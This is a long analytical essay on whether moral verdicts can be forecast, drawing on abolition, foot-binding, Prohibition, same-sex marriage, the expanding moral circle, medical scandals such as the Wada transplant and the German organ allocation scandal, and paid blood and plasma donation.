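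Wyman-McCarthy (2023), in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, thinks that nobody in the late 1780s could have predicted how quickly the British antislavery movement would spread. Within a decade, petitions were arriving from all over Britain and many families had stopped buying sugar grown by slaves. In 1792 the House of Commons resolved to end the slave trade in 1796. An observer that year could reasonably have forecast the end of the trade within a few years, but the French Revolution provoked a conservative backlash in Britain and the trade continued.

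By 1805 abolition bills had failed eleven times in 15 years, according to UK Parliament's *Parliament abolishes the slave trade*. Someone who knew only this record might have used Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the next attempt's chance of success as (s + 1)/(n + 2), where s is the number of successes in n attempts. With no successes in eleven attempts, the estimate is 1/13, or about 8%. Two years later the Commons voted for abolition by 283 to 16, according to the history magazine HistoryNet.

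There were better clues than the number of defeats. In 1806 the government introduced a bill to stop British traders from supplying slaves to foreign colonies, and it passed its early stages almost unnoticed. It ended about three-quarters of the British slave trade, according to HistoryNet, and British planters in the West Indies supported it because it hurt their competitors. The arguments had also changed. In February 1807, according to the parliamentary record Hansard, a speaker said that the trade's defenders had given up the argument of principle and now defended it only as a question of "policy and justice". He opposed the trade and may have exaggerated, since he was also answering a claim that Scripture supported it and a general who had called it a blessing.

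Foot-binding in China ended even faster. Families had bound their daughters' feet for centuries, and the Qing dynasty banned the practice in the 1660s but gave up within a few years. In 1898 the reformer Kang Youwei asked the emperor for a new ban, complaining that foreigners ridiculed China for the custom. An informed observer would have expected a new ban to fail too, given what happened to the first. In Dingxian, a rural county south-west of Beijing, the share of girls with bound feet had fallen only from about 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899. At that rate the practice would have lasted until the 2080s, but by 1919 families there had almost entirely stopped.

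The political scientist Gerry Mackie explains this with a model much like the threshold models of protest. Parents bound their daughters' feet to make them marriageable, so a family that stopped alone risked leaving its daughters unmarried. Reformers therefore persuaded groups of families to pledge that they would neither bind their daughters' feet nor let their sons marry women with bound feet. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah attributes the change to a new sense of national honour. The anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates think that foot-binding kept girls sitting at handwork, such as spinning, and that it ended when factory-made cloth made this work worthless. A forecaster in 1899 would have needed to know which explanation was right to decide whether to track the pledges, the newspapers or the price of yarn.

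In the United States, the Eighteenth Amendment banned the making and sale of alcohol from January 1920. Ten years later Senator Morris Sheppard, who helped write it, said it was as likely to be repealed as a hummingbird was to fly to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail. He had a good institutional argument, since any 13 of the 48 states could block repeal. But the Depression made the tax revenue and jobs lost to the ban seem much more important, and the Democrats won the 1932 election on a promise of repeal. Congress sent the question to special state conventions instead of the state legislatures, and the states completed repeal less than ten months later, in December 1933.

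National Prohibition is a debatable example of a moral verdict, because it lasted less than 14 years and many Americans kept drinking. Someone who forecast in 1915 that the country would ban alcohol would have looked right in 1925 but wrong in 1935.

Same-sex marriage also looked very unlikely for a long time. In 1972 the US Supreme Court dismissed a Minnesota couple's appeal in a single sentence, saying it raised no substantial federal question. In 1996 the Senate voted 85 to 14 to deny federal recognition to same-sex marriages, and in 2004 voters in 13 states added bans to their constitutions. The Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in June 2015.

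By then, some forecasters had predicted the change. In April 2009 the statistician Nate Silver used the trend in state votes and measures of how religious each state was to estimate that almost half of the states would vote against a ban on same-sex marriage by 2012, and that Mississippi would be last, in 2024. He was too optimistic about Maine, where voters overturned a new same-sex marriage law later in 2009, but he was right that opinion was moving quickly. His model forecast only votes, so it could not have predicted that a court would settle the matter for all the states at once. Like Sir John Cameron's forecast about cremation, it started from a trend that was already visible.

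In all four cases, until shortly before the practice ended, there were good reasons to expect it to continue. This is weaker evidence against forecasting than it seems, because people like to repeat forecasts that turned out to be absurd. Plenty of Americans campaigned for the repeal of Prohibition in 1930 and presumably thought they could win, but they are rarely quoted because their predictions were less memorable.

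### Whether the abolition of slavery could have failed

Historians have argued more about abolition than about the other three cases. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Christopher Leslie Brown argues that Britons' existing values were enough for them to see that slavery was wrong. Many who learned about the slave trade were horrified but did nothing, much as people today disapprove of cruelty to animals but continue to eat meat. A survey in 1770 might have found widespread disapproval of slavery but no sign that a movement was coming.

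Brown attributes the timing to the American Revolution. Slavery had benefited nearly everyone with power in the empire, so few of them had reason to raise the subject. In the 1770s the two sides began to use it against each other, with Americans blaming British slave merchants and the British blaming American planters. After losing the war, Britons also began to question what their empire was for. Several groups then found that opposing the slave trade helped them with other aims. According to Wyman-McCarthy, it let Evangelicals make piety fashionable and helped Quakers strengthen their group identity. Thomas Clarkson, who became the movement's leading organiser in his twenties, hoped to make his name. Brown does not think these aims made any of them insincere.

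In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill uses this history to argue that abolition was contingent. Wyman-McCarthy points out that Brown emphasises the movement's dependence on an unusual moment, while MacAskill emphasises the choices that activists made during it. MacAskill qualifies his claim, saying that abolition "at least arguably, was significantly contingent" (quoted in *Reclaiming Moral Capital*).

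MacAskill's choice of evidence may make abolition look more contingent than it was. In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, he explains that he focuses on the parts of the history that seem unexpected or hard to explain. He says little about resistance by enslaved people because it is easy to explain. But that resistance existed wherever slavery did, so it would have put pressure on slaveholders even if no abolitionist committee had formed in London.

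Brown has described the odds in different ways. In an interview with Rob Wiblin for *The 80,000 Hours Podcast*, he called the changes of the nineteenth century "very unlikely". In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, he says that abolition was not inevitable, but that he is not calling it unlikely or highly contingent, and that there is no way to know what would have happened otherwise. Brown thinks that if Clarkson had died as a child, Britain might still have had an antislavery movement, but a different one.

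The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain gave up slavery because its Caribbean colonies were becoming less profitable and its new industries no longer needed them. Economic historians have since shown that slavery was still profitable in many of those colonies, and Brown knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave it up because it had become unprofitable. This shows that the owners would not have ended slavery themselves, but industrialisation could still have ended it by giving power to people who owned no slaves. Brown accepts that much of the abolition movement's support came from people wealthy enough to take part in politics but not to own slaves, and he thinks historians have yet to settle how the Industrial Revolution and abolition were connected. *Does Moral Philosophy Drive Moral Progress?* similarly notes that many white Northerners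 in the United States opposed slavery because they feared that rich slaveholders would buy the best land.

In a moral version of this argument, people gradually come to care more about harm and fairness, which would have turned them against slavery sooner or later. When Wiblin put this to him, Brown asked whether these concerns came before the antislavery movement or were partly a result of it. The same question applies to the theory that arguments about harm and fairness win in the long run. If campaigns lead people to give more weight to cruelty, the values a forecaster measures beforehand will differ from those that decide the verdict.

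Brown argues that the near-universal ban on slavery doesn't show that every society would eventually have rejected it. Countries did not decide independently, he says, because Britain used its navy and diplomacy to make others give up the slave trade. He goes too far when he says no country abolished slavery without Britain's example or force. Pennsylvania passed a law for gradual abolition in 1780, and enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, freed themselves in a revolution that began in 1791. But early abolition could also be reversed. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794 and restored it in 1802.

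There is strong evidence that abolition could have come decades earlier or later, but much weaker evidence that slavery could have lasted until today. Brown thinks slavery could have continued well into the twentieth century. Even with that delay, a forecaster in 1780 who predicted only that slavery would be illegal by 2000 might still have been right.

### Theories about the direction of moral change

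Some philosophers think that moral change has a general direction, which would help a forecaster even if the timing of each change depended on chance. The best-known version of this view comes from Peter Singer's *The Expanding Circle* (1981). A society's *moral circle* is the set of beings whose interests it treats as mattering morally. According to Albersmeier's *The Concept of Moral Progress* (2022), Singer thinks that moral progress consists mainly in adding beings to the circle. Singer argues that once people have to justify their conduct to others from a disinterested point of view, they find it hard to explain why only their own group should count.

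Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018) that evolution left people able to include or exclude outsiders, and that people tend to exclude them when they feel threatened by disease, violence or scarcity. If they are right, the moral circle should widen in safe and prosperous periods and shrink in dangerous ones, so a forecaster would need to predict wars and epidemics in order to predict moral change. Buchanan and Powell also list kinds of moral progress that don't involve the circle, such as a better understanding of virtues.

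In *Moral Teleology*, the philosopher Hanno Sauer defends the broader claim that social change is biased towards moral improvement. He thinks societies pass useful norms and institutions on to later generations, which can improve them further, but he does not think history has a fixed end point. He treats the widening circle as one type of progress among many, often a by-product of more fundamental moral gains. He thinks growth in the size of societies is one cause of the widening.

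Even if Sauer is right, his theory is hard to use for forecasting. To predict the verdict on a new option, a forecaster would have to know which verdict is an improvement, which is what the society is arguing about. Many supporters of Prohibition in 1915 considered it moral progress, and many supporters of repeal in 1933 thought the same of repeal.

Cecilie Eriksen is more sceptical about general theories. According to Klenk and colleagues, she argues that moral revolutions have too many different causes for one or a few recurring mechanisms to explain them. In *Moral Change in Philosophy and Anthropology*, she and Nora Hämäläinen write that the paths of moral change are "often unpredictable" and that people can trace the causes only in hindsight. One of their examples is the Covid-19 pandemic, which within weeks turned coughing in public from a minor rudeness into a moral offence, and visiting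 elderly relatives from a duty into a danger.

This example shows that the event was unpredictable, but not that the moral response to it was. A thoughtful forecaster who was told about the virus in 2018 could probably have predicted both changes from people's ordinary wish to avoid harming others. Eriksen also accepts that research might show which causes are most likely to matter in a particular area, such as schools or the law. Her view therefore counts against a single rule for all moral change but allows narrower or conditional forecasts.

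### The expanding circle as a forecasting rule

The idea of a widening circle is older than Singer's book. In *History of European Morals* (1869), the historian W. E. H. Lecky described concern spreading from the family to the class, the nation, all humanity and finally animals. We can test this idea as a forecast by stating it as a rule: if a society gives some beings' interests less weight than those of its full members, it will give those beings' interests more weight a century later.

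The table applies the rule to Britain and the United States, judging weight by law and common practice. The scores are rough judgments.

| Beings | From 1800 to 1900 | From 1900 to 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Enslaved people and their descendants | Right. Both countries abolished slavery. | Right. Both countries banned racial discrimination in many areas of life. |
| Women | Right. Married women gained the right to own property. | Right. Women gained the vote and equal legal status in most areas. |
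| Animals | Mixed. Both countries passed laws against cruelty, but most uses of animals continued. | Mixed. Legal protection grew, but so did factory farming. |
| Ancestors and the dead | Unclear. Victorians held elaborate funerals, but an 1832 British law gave unclaimed bodies to anatomists. | Wrong. Mourning customs declined, and families did less to tend graves and honour ancestors. |
| The unborn | Right. Britain and most American states passed stricter laws against abortion. | Wrong. Britain legalised most abortions in 1967, and the US Supreme Court protected abortion in 1973. |

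Over the two centuries, the rule was right five times and wrong twice, with three results mixed or unclear. But Lecky wrote after Britain and the United States had abolished slavery, and he is unlikely to have proposed a rule that conflicted with abolition. The period from 1900 to 2000 is therefore a fairer test. In that period, the rule was right twice and wrong twice, with one mixed result.

The rule's score also depends on which cases are listed. Adding religious minorities, disabled people and gay people would raise it, while adding the examples in Gwern's essay *The Narrowing Circle* would lower it. Gwern argues that modern Western societies have dropped many beings from the circle, including gods, ancestors, fetuses and sacred animals, and that people overlook these cases because they no longer think the beings matter. The ancient Greeks consulted gods on affairs of state and punished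 offences against them. Wealthy people once paid for prayers to be said for their souls forever, but courts are now reluctant to enforce such permanent instructions. Gwern also includes prisoners, citing rape and long solitary confinement in American prisons.

Some of these cases reflect changed beliefs about facts. Gwern quotes C. S. Lewis's observation that people stopped executing witches because they stopped believing in them, which is not a change of moral principle. Similarly, someone who stops sacrificing to Apollo may have concluded that Apollo does not exist. This distinction is a reasonable defence of the claim that people's values have widened, but anyone predicting how a society will treat some being still has to predict both what people will believe about it and how much they will care.

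*Does Moral Philosophy Drive Moral Progress?* notes that the Indian emperor Ashoka restricted the killing of animals in the third century BCE, and argues that people have probably treated animals worse since then. *The Moral Circle is not a Circle* replies that treatment and moral regard are separate, and that factory farming did not shrink the circle in the West because farmed animals were already well outside it. Even if that is true of attitudes, a verdict also includes law and practice, so a forecaster in 1900 who expected growing concern for animals to make farming kinder would have been badly wrong about chickens.

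Changes in attitudes to abortion fit the pattern of a widening moral circle in some periods but not in others. Gwern suggests that attitudes to abortion and infanticide move in cycles or at random, since different societies have required, banned and permitted them at different times. The latest change came in 2022, when the US Supreme Court allowed states to ban abortion again. According to Klenk and colleagues, the philosopher Robert Baker argues that the stethoscope and the microscope helped to make abortion seem immoral to Americans in the nineteenth century. Nobody in 1800 could have predicted that effect by measuring how much people cared about the unborn.

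In 2016, the psychologist Daniel Crimston and colleagues published the Moral Expansiveness Scale, which measures the circle directly. It asks people to place 30 entities, including relatives, foreigners, murderers, chimpanzees, bees and trees, in the inner circle of moral concern (3 points), the outer circle (2), the fringes (1) or outside (0), so totals range from 0 to 90. Repeating the survey over decades would show whether the circle was widening. But the scale has no category for gods, the dead or embryos, so totals could rise while concern for all of them fell sharply.

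The scale also lets people give every entity a high score, although time and money are limited. In a 2019 study, Adam Waytz and colleagues had Americans divide 100 points of moral concern among groups ranging from their immediate family to everything in existence. Liberals gave more than conservatives to the distant groups and less to the close ones. This result was partly unavoidable, since the total was fixed and giving more to one group left less for the others. Real societies probably fall somewhere between unlimited and fixed concern. Women could gain the vote without men losing it, but money a government spends on foreign aid cannot also pay for pensions.

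Gwern raises a more basic puzzle about any such rule, which is why people who could foresee that they would come to care about some group would not start caring now. He compares this to efficient markets, where investors who know that a price will rise buy at once, so it rises immediately. He answers that morality may not be efficient in this sense, because older people may be set in their ways while the young are still open to change. Brown's history suggests another reason, that people may already agree with the future verdict but find it too inconvenient to act on. A forecaster could then learn something from what people feel guilty about. But people felt guilty about slavery long before anyone organised against the slave trade, so guilt is little help in predicting when a change will come.

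### When the circle widens on both sides

The rule doesn't help predict the verdict on a new option when widening concern favours both sides. Consider a fertility treatment that creates several embryos and destroys the unused ones. Concern might widen to include the embryos, which would count against the treatment, or it might equally widen to include infertile couples whose suffering others had dismissed, which would count in its favour.

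Let P be the weight that a society gives to the would-be parents and E the weight it gives to the embryos. Suppose that the treatment helps the parents as much as it harms the embryos, so the society accepts the treatment when P is greater than E. If P starts at 0.5 and E at 0.4, the society accepts it. If the weights then rise to 0.7 and 0.5, the society will still accept the treatment, but if they rise to 0.6 and 0.8, the society will reject it. The rule correctly predicts that both weights will rise, but that isn't enough to predict the verdict.

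Two similar countries can therefore both widen their moral circles and still reach different verdicts. In 1990, Britain passed a law allowing research on embryos up to 14 days old, and Germany passed one banning such research. Supporters of the British law could appeal to the interests of future patients, while supporters of the German law could appeal to those of the embryos.

The same problem affects some of the historical cases. Many supporters of Prohibition spoke for the wives and children of violent drinkers, who had little legal protection. Someone applying the rule in 1910 could reasonably have predicted a lasting ban. The rule works best when the excluded beings want something and only those who benefit from excluding them would lose, as with slavery. Disputes about new medical techniques often have vulnerable parties on both sides.

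### Moral revolutions that failed

All of this evidence comes from a biased sample, because historians and philosophers mostly study moral revolutions that succeeded. Klenk and colleagues note that philosophers seem to approve of nearly all the changes they use as examples. Baker is an exception, because he counts Nazi medical ethics as a moral revolution although he condemns it.

Historians can't calculate a moral campaign's chance of success from the successful campaigns alone. Suppose they study 20 successful campaigns and find that 16 aimed to widen the moral circle. If 80 other campaigns failed, and 64 of those also aimed to widen the circle, then campaigns of this kind had a 20% chance of success, the same as other campaigns. In that case, the 16 successes would not support the rule.

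The failures are also hard to find, partly because some campaigns never began: the people who might have led them kept quiet. *Does Moral Philosophy Drive Moral Progress?* gives the example of Jeremy Bentham, who privately favoured votes for women but left them out of his proposals because he feared ridicule. He also wrote essays against the criminalisation of sodomy but never published them. Both causes eventually won, so historians now regard him as ahead of his time. Other people must have kept quiet about equally radical opinions that never won support, and hardly anyone reads their papers.

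Researchers could reduce this bias by choosing the cases before looking at the outcomes. For example, they could list every moral cause on which people petitioned Parliament in 1840, record which beings each cause would have protected, and then find out what happened to it over the next century. They would need to judge each cause from documents written before anyone knew its outcome. If campaigns to widen the circle succeeded much more often than other campaigns, forecasters would have a base rate for new options.

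## Scandals and other sudden events in medicine

A dispute over a medical technique can change course in weeks after a patient dies or a newspaper exposes a doctor, whereas the campaign against the slave trade took decades. Political scientists use the term *focusing event* for a sudden, widely reported event that draws attention to an issue. In *After Disaster*, Thomas Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to explain why some disasters change policy and others don't. Birkland (2018) later argued for limiting the term to events that are both sudden and unpredictable.

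Attention alone seldom lasts long enough to settle a verdict. Someone has to turn the event into a story about what is wrong with a practice, usually with a culprit. Birkland notes that events make advocates' arguments more effective, so events are most useful to groups that already have members and a proposal. If such a group gets a law passed before attention fades, the law remains afterward. But the effects of focusing events vary over time and across policy areas, according to *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*.

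A scandal may lead society to a verdict it would not otherwise have reached. Or it may only bring out objections that people already had, in which case another scandal would probably have done the same sooner or later. Surveys from before the scandal can help to show which happened, because they record whether people already objected. Comparisons with other countries can also help, because if the scandal decided the verdict, similar countries without one should have judged differently. If a scandal's effect fades within a year or two, it only interrupted a practice that people continued to accept.

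### The Wada heart transplant

On 8 August 1968 the surgeon Juro Wada performed Japan's first heart transplant, at a university hospital in Sapporo. The donor was a 21-year-old student who had drowned, and the 18-year-old recipient lived for 83 days. Critics accused Wada of killing the donor, but prosecutors dropped the case for lack of evidence, according to The Japan Times (2011). The dispute was about *brain death*, the irreversible loss of brain function in someone whose heart still beats with the help of a ventilator. Japanese surgeons did not transplant another heart until February 1999, after a 1997 law allowed them to use brain-dead donors.

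Heart transplants nearly stopped in other countries too, so Wada can't be blamed for the whole gap. In *Changes in newspaper coverage on transplants from brain dead donors*, Ino describes how newspapers followed Philip Blaiberg, a South African dentist who lived for 594 days with a new heart. When he died in August 1969, surgeons around the world had performed 146 heart transplants. Only 21 of the recipients were known to be alive, and nine of those had been operated on in the previous two months. The main problem was that patients' bodies rejected the new hearts, and surgeons had no good way to prevent this until the drug cyclosporine became available in the early 1980s.

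So for about half of the 30 years, Japan did much the same as everyone else. The scandal can explain only the other half, when surgeons elsewhere had resumed and those in Japan had not.

The anthropologist Margaret Lock (1997), in *Culture, Technology and the New Death*, notes that people also doubted whether the donor in the world's first heart transplant, in South Africa in 1967, had really been dead. A month later, the physician treating the donor for Blaiberg's transplant had to send surgeons away from the ward, insisting that his patient was still alive. Lock describes a national debate in Japan that lasted for decades and covered harmony, individualism and the country's relationship with the West, whereas the North American public took little interest in brain death. If similar doubts had such different results, the operation itself cannot be the whole explanation. *Conscience in health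 care and the definitions of death* reports that many people considered Japanese antipathy to brain death the main reason the law took so long.

This supports the view that the scandal brought out objections people already held, though few signs of them had appeared beforehand. Ten days before the operation, the philosopher Takezo Kaneko wrote sympathetically about Blaiberg in the Yomiuri Shimbun, one of Japan's largest newspapers. When Wada's patient died that October, Ino finds, the press mourned him and did not immediately criticise Wada. The accusation of murder came in January 1969. Readers' letters defended Wada at first, and praise only gradually gave way to suspicion. A forecaster following the Japanese press in July 1968 would probably have expected heart transplants to be accepted. But few people had yet had reason to think about brain death, so a survey might have missed an objection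 that appeared as soon as they thought about it.

Wada later listed at least eight occasions when he thought Japan could have resumed heart transplants. A single operation is unlikely to have blocked all of them unless something kept the opposition going. The opposition was also fairly specific, since kidney transplants continued and the government approved a donor card system in 1977, according to *Public appraisal of government efforts and participation intent in medico-ethical policymaking*. Most plausibly, doubts about brain death would have caused a dispute in Japan anyway, and the Wada case made it longer and more bitter by giving opponents an example.

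### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old American, had a mild form of a genetic disease that lets ammonia build up in the blood. He controlled it with medication, but in 1999 he volunteered for a gene therapy trial in Philadelphia to help others with the disease. Doctors injected a modified virus carrying a working copy of the faulty gene into an artery leading to his liver. His immune system reacted far more strongly than other patients' had, and he died four days later. According to *CRISPR Gene Therapy*, two monkeys had developed similar fatal liver damage in earlier tests.

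Gelsinger's father Paul became a critic of the system for overseeing research. In 2001 he wrote that research volunteers most want a system they can trust, according to *Why too much biomedical research is often undeserving of the public's trust*. Regulators tightened their oversight of trials. Then two children in a French gene therapy trial developed a leukaemia-like illness, and in January 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration halted all trials that used the same type of virus in blood stem cells. It eased the ban that April, according to *DNA as Therapeutics*.

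*Biological Barriers for Drug Delivery and Development of Innovative Therapeutic Approaches* says that these cases more or less stopped the development of gene therapies. European regulators did not approve one until 2012, 13 years after Gelsinger's death. But his death can't explain all of that delay, because the treatments mostly didn't work yet. Trials had begun in 1990, and *DNA as Therapeutics* reports little progress since then.

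The French cases are good evidence that gene therapy would have had a crisis within about three years even if Gelsinger had not joined the trial, though for a different medical reason. Neither crisis turned society against gene therapy for the sick. People objected to the risks and to how researchers had run Gelsinger's trial, and regulators could address both with stricter rules. *Small populations, big impact*, a recent review, describes some of the reactions to such events as disproportionate, but also credits the events with lessons that strengthened the field.

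### The German organ allocation scandal

In the summer of 2012 the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung revealed that doctors at German transplant clinics had falsified data to move their own patients up the waiting list. Investigators found breaches at liver transplant clinics in Göttingen, Münster, Munich and Leipzig, according to *Impact of gender and professional education on attitudes towards financial incentives*. The number of organs donated fell by almost 13% that year, and the German Foundation for Organ Transplantation (DSO) said the scandal had "massively shaken" public trust, as the Associated Press reported in *Organ donations fall in Germany after scandal* (2013).

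The table gives figures from Nashan (2020), in *Organ Donation in Germany*. Potential donors are patients who died with severe brain damage while on a ventilator and had no condition that ruled out donation. Hospitals must report such patients to the DSO.

| Year | Potential donors | Reported by hospitals | Share reported | Actual donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 23,937 | 2,760 | 11.5% | 1,296 |
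| 2011 | 24,079 | 2,778 | 11.5% | 1,200 |
| 2012 | 23,700 | 2,594 | 10.9% | 1,046 |
| 2013 | 25,101 | 2,221 | 8.8% | 876 |
| 2014 | 25,264 | 2,170 | 8.6% | 864 |
| 2015 | 27,258 | 2,245 | 8.2% | 877 |

Nashan rejects the scandal as an explanation, because the decline began before 2012 and surveys found no general fall in public acceptance afterwards. The share of Germans who said they had a donor card rose from 17% in 2008 to 36% in 2018. *How Large is the Potential of Brain Dead Donors* also reports that attitudes stayed positive, but attributes the drop in 2012 to the scandal.

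Both could be partly right. If the number of donors had kept falling at the 2011 rate of 7.4% a year, there would have been about 1,029 in 2013. There were 876, so a little under half of the fall since 2011 went beyond the earlier trend, though a single year is weak evidence of a trend. Hospitals reported the same share of potential donors in 2010 and 2011, then a much smaller share in 2013, the first full year after the scandal. The scandal may therefore have reduced donations by affecting hospital staff, even though public opinion stayed stable.

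An Italian study makes this more plausible. *Retrieving Organs, Losing Motivation?* (Mähr, Sangrigoli and colleagues, 2025) examined two corruption scandals in 2001 and 2002 at the Molinette hospital in Turin, which coordinates organ donation in two regions. It compared these regions with two neighbouring ones coordinated by a different centre. News about a corrupt hospital manager had no significant effect. After news about a surgeon, intensive care staff reported about 35% fewer donors over ten months than they otherwise would have, but families refused no more often than before. The researchers could not tell whether staff had lost motivation or expected families to refuse.

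In Turin the effect faded within five to ten months. In Germany the number of donors kept falling, to 797 in 2017. It had recovered to 985 by 2025, the highest since 2012, according to the DSO's *Jahresbericht Organspende und Transplantation in Deutschland 2025* (2026). That is still 24% below the 2010 figure. The number has risen further this year, with 772 donors in the first nine months, as Deutsches Ärzteblatt reported in *Organspende* (2026). The long slump is hard to blame on the scandal alone, since Turin had no such slump and Nashan finds that some German university hospitals report ten times as many of their potential donors as others do.

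Germans' moral verdict on organ donation barely changed, and in 2020, 82% had a positive attitude towards it. A forecaster who judged opinion by the number of donors would have wrongly concluded that Germans were turning against it. Parliament passed a law in July 2012 that lets inspectors visit transplant clinics without any specific suspicion, according to DRZE's *Inspections in German Transplantation Centers*. The timing, so close to the first reports, suggests that lawmakers had been working on the law before the scandal broke.

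### Scandals that left the verdict standing

Some scandals hardly affect what people think of the practice involved. In 1992 an American court convicted the fertility doctor Cecil Jacobson of fraud and perjury, partly for secretly using his own sperm to inseminate patients. Decades later, home DNA tests exposed others, including Donald Cline of Indianapolis, who had fathered dozens of his patients' children. Indiana responded in 2019 by outlawing this kind of deception, but insemination with donated sperm remained legal and widely accepted.

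Cline's patients had wanted a donor's sperm and objected to being deceived about whose it was, which implies that they would have accepted the practice if he had been honest. The German scandal was similar, since falsifying a waiting list is wrong only if there is a fair way to allocate organs. The objection to Wada's operation would apply even to an honest surgeon, because if a person with a beating heart is still alive, every heart transplant from a brain-dead donor kills someone. A forecaster can therefore learn a good deal by asking whether an objection would remain if everyone followed the rules.

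This test isn't sufficient, however. In 1980 the BBC programme Panorama questioned the criteria for brain death, an objection to the practice itself. Organ donations in Britain fell sharply but recovered after a little over a year, as Mähr and colleagues note. Britain already had an established transplant programme, with doctors to defend it and patients who had benefited from it, while Japan had only one patient, who had died. This compares only two countries, but it suggests that a scandal does the most damage before a practice has had time to win supporters.

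### Forecasting without a date

People in 1967 could have guessed that early heart transplants would go badly, though not that a student would drown near Sapporo the next summer and become the donor for Japan's first. Only 21 of the first 146 recipients were known to be alive in August 1969, so a country's first patient was likely to die within months. Forecasters can estimate the yearly chance of a scandal by counting past ones in similar fields, such as those over deaths in trials or contaminated blood, but they cannot predict when the next will come.

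If scandals can decide society's verdict on a new medical practice, a forecaster's most important task is to estimate how quickly the practice will become established. Suppose a practice has a 10% chance of a major scandal each year and that, until it has won enough supporters, a scandal has a 30% chance of turning society against it for good. If winning that support takes five years, the chance of at least one scandal in that time is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, and the chance of lasting rejection is about 12%, counting only the first scandal. If it takes 15 years, these figures rise to 79% and 24%.

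Now suppose that scandals only release objections, and that there is a 25% chance that strong hidden objections to the practice exist. With a 10% chance of a scandal each year, one is almost certain within 50 years, so the chance of rejection is about 25% whether the scandal comes in year 2 or year 30. The forecaster should then concentrate on looking for those objections.

Researchers could look for practices that are vulnerable to scandal before any scandal happens. They could describe a new practice to two randomly assigned groups, tell only one group about an imagined death or fraud involving it, and compare how acceptable each group finds the practice. Asking both groups again six months later would show whether the difference had faded. People may react less strongly to an imagined scandal than to a real one in which they see someone's name and photograph, so the experiment would be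 better at showing which practices are vulnerable than at predicting how far support would fall.

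## Payment for blood and organs as a comparison between countries

Japan's long break from heart transplants is hard to interpret, partly because Japan differed from Western countries in many ways. Payment for blood and organs allows closer comparisons. Germans can accept money for plasma, the liquid part of the blood, but Italian law forbids it. Americans can sell plasma twice a week but can go to prison for selling a kidney, which is legal in Iran.

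Most rich countries learned to use human blood and organs in medicine at about the same time, so each had to judge much the same new option of paying people for them. If countries with similar values reached opposite verdicts, path dependence may explain the difference. But the countries also differ in religion and health care, and their values may be less similar than they look.

### Titmuss and his critics

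Richard Titmuss, a professor of social administration in London, made the best-known comparison in *The Gift Relationship* (1970). The book grew out of his long dispute with a think tank that wanted to introduce prices into social services, according to *Blood, Politics, and Social Science*. Britain had kept its centralised blood service from the Second World War, which did not pay donors. Stewart reports that donations in England and Wales rose from just under half a million a year in the late 1940s to about 1.5 million by the late 1960s. American hospitals got blood from volunteers, patients' relatives and paid donors.

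Titmuss argued that paying donors reduced both the quality and the supply of blood, according to AcaWiki's *The gift relationship*. Laboratories then had no reliable test for hepatitis, so doctors depended on donors to be honest about their health, and people who needed the money had a reason to lie. Titmuss also thought that trade in blood made people less willing to help strangers.

The economist Kenneth Arrow replied in 1972 with a friendly but critical review, summarised in AcaWiki's *Gifts and exchanges*. Arrow doubted that payment would discourage giving, since a market adds the option of selling and leaves everyone free to give. He also couldn't see why a commercial system would waste more blood. Peter Singer, in *Altruism and Commerce*, answered that Titmuss had explained why: blood is perishable, so an efficient service needs a steady supply. Singer also argued that a price changes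 what a donor gives, because once blood is for sale, a donation only saves someone the price instead of providing something money couldn't buy.

Healy, in *Last Best Gifts*, credits Titmuss's book with prompting the United States to reorganise its supply of whole blood around volunteers. From 1978, federal rules required labels showing whether blood for transfusion came from a paid donor or a volunteer, and hospitals largely stopped using paid blood. Americans reversed an established practice within about a decade, without changing their health system and presumably without much change in their values. Unpaid donors now give more than 85% of blood donations worldwide, according to AABB's *Voluntary Donations Now Account for More Than 85% of Global Blood Collections* (2026).

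### Collection and the meaning of giving

Titmuss and Arrow wrote mainly about donors' motives, while the sociologist Kieran Healy studied the organisations that collect blood. In *Three ways to Tap a Vein*, Healy (1998) used a 1993 survey of 14 European countries to test whether the way a country organises collection affects who gives. Depending on the country, the state, the Red Cross or independent blood banks collected the blood. The published version, *Embedded altruism*, reports that donors were more likely to be religiously active and to volunteer for other causes where the Red Cross was in charge, but not under the other two systems.

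Healy concludes that collection systems produce their own donor populations by giving people different opportunities to donate. In his later book he adds that these organisations tell the public what giving means. A blood service that describes blood as a gift for decades may create the attitude that later seems to explain why the country's donors are unpaid.

This makes it hard to infer a country's original values from surveys taken after it has chosen a system. Brown raised a similar doubt about whether concern over cruelty came before the antislavery movement. Healy's survey covers only one year, so it cannot rule out the opposite explanation, that countries with strong traditions of religious volunteering were more likely to leave blood collection to the Red Cross.

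### Paid plasma

The American plasma industry survived the turn to volunteers for whole blood. Manufacturers use plasma to make clotting factors for people with haemophilia and antibodies (immunoglobulins) for people with immune disorders. In plasmapheresis, a machine separates the plasma and returns the red cells to the donor, who can donate again within days. Ethical Systems' *Is Donated Blood a Gift or a Commodity?* describes how these treatments and plasmapheresis created a booming plasma industry in the 1960s and 1970s.

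The United States therefore has opposite arrangements for different parts of blood, within one population that has one set of values. The difference is partly practical, because giving plasma takes longer and companies want donors to return often. But the arrangement also suited everyone who had already invested in it. KEDT (2025), a Texas broadcaster, reports that more than 100,000 Americans now sell plasma every day and that in many cities the centres cluster in poorer neighbourhoods.

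The world collected about 90 million litres of plasma for medicines in 2024. *Global Plasma Collection* (Hotchko, 2026) estimates that 66% came from North America, nearly all of it from the United States, 20% from Asia and the Pacific, and 13% from Europe. Companies supply 52% of the EU's plasma, though they collect it in only four countries, which have a quarter of the EU's population. Those four countries must therefore provide at least three times as much plasma per head as the rest of the EU.

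Pant, Bagha and McGill compare three of these countries with the United States:

| Country | How often a person may give plasma | Litres per 1,000 people, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | More than 100 times a year | 113 |
| Austria | Up to 50 times a year | 75 |
| Czech Republic | Once every two weeks | 45 |
| Germany | Up to 60 times a year | 36 |

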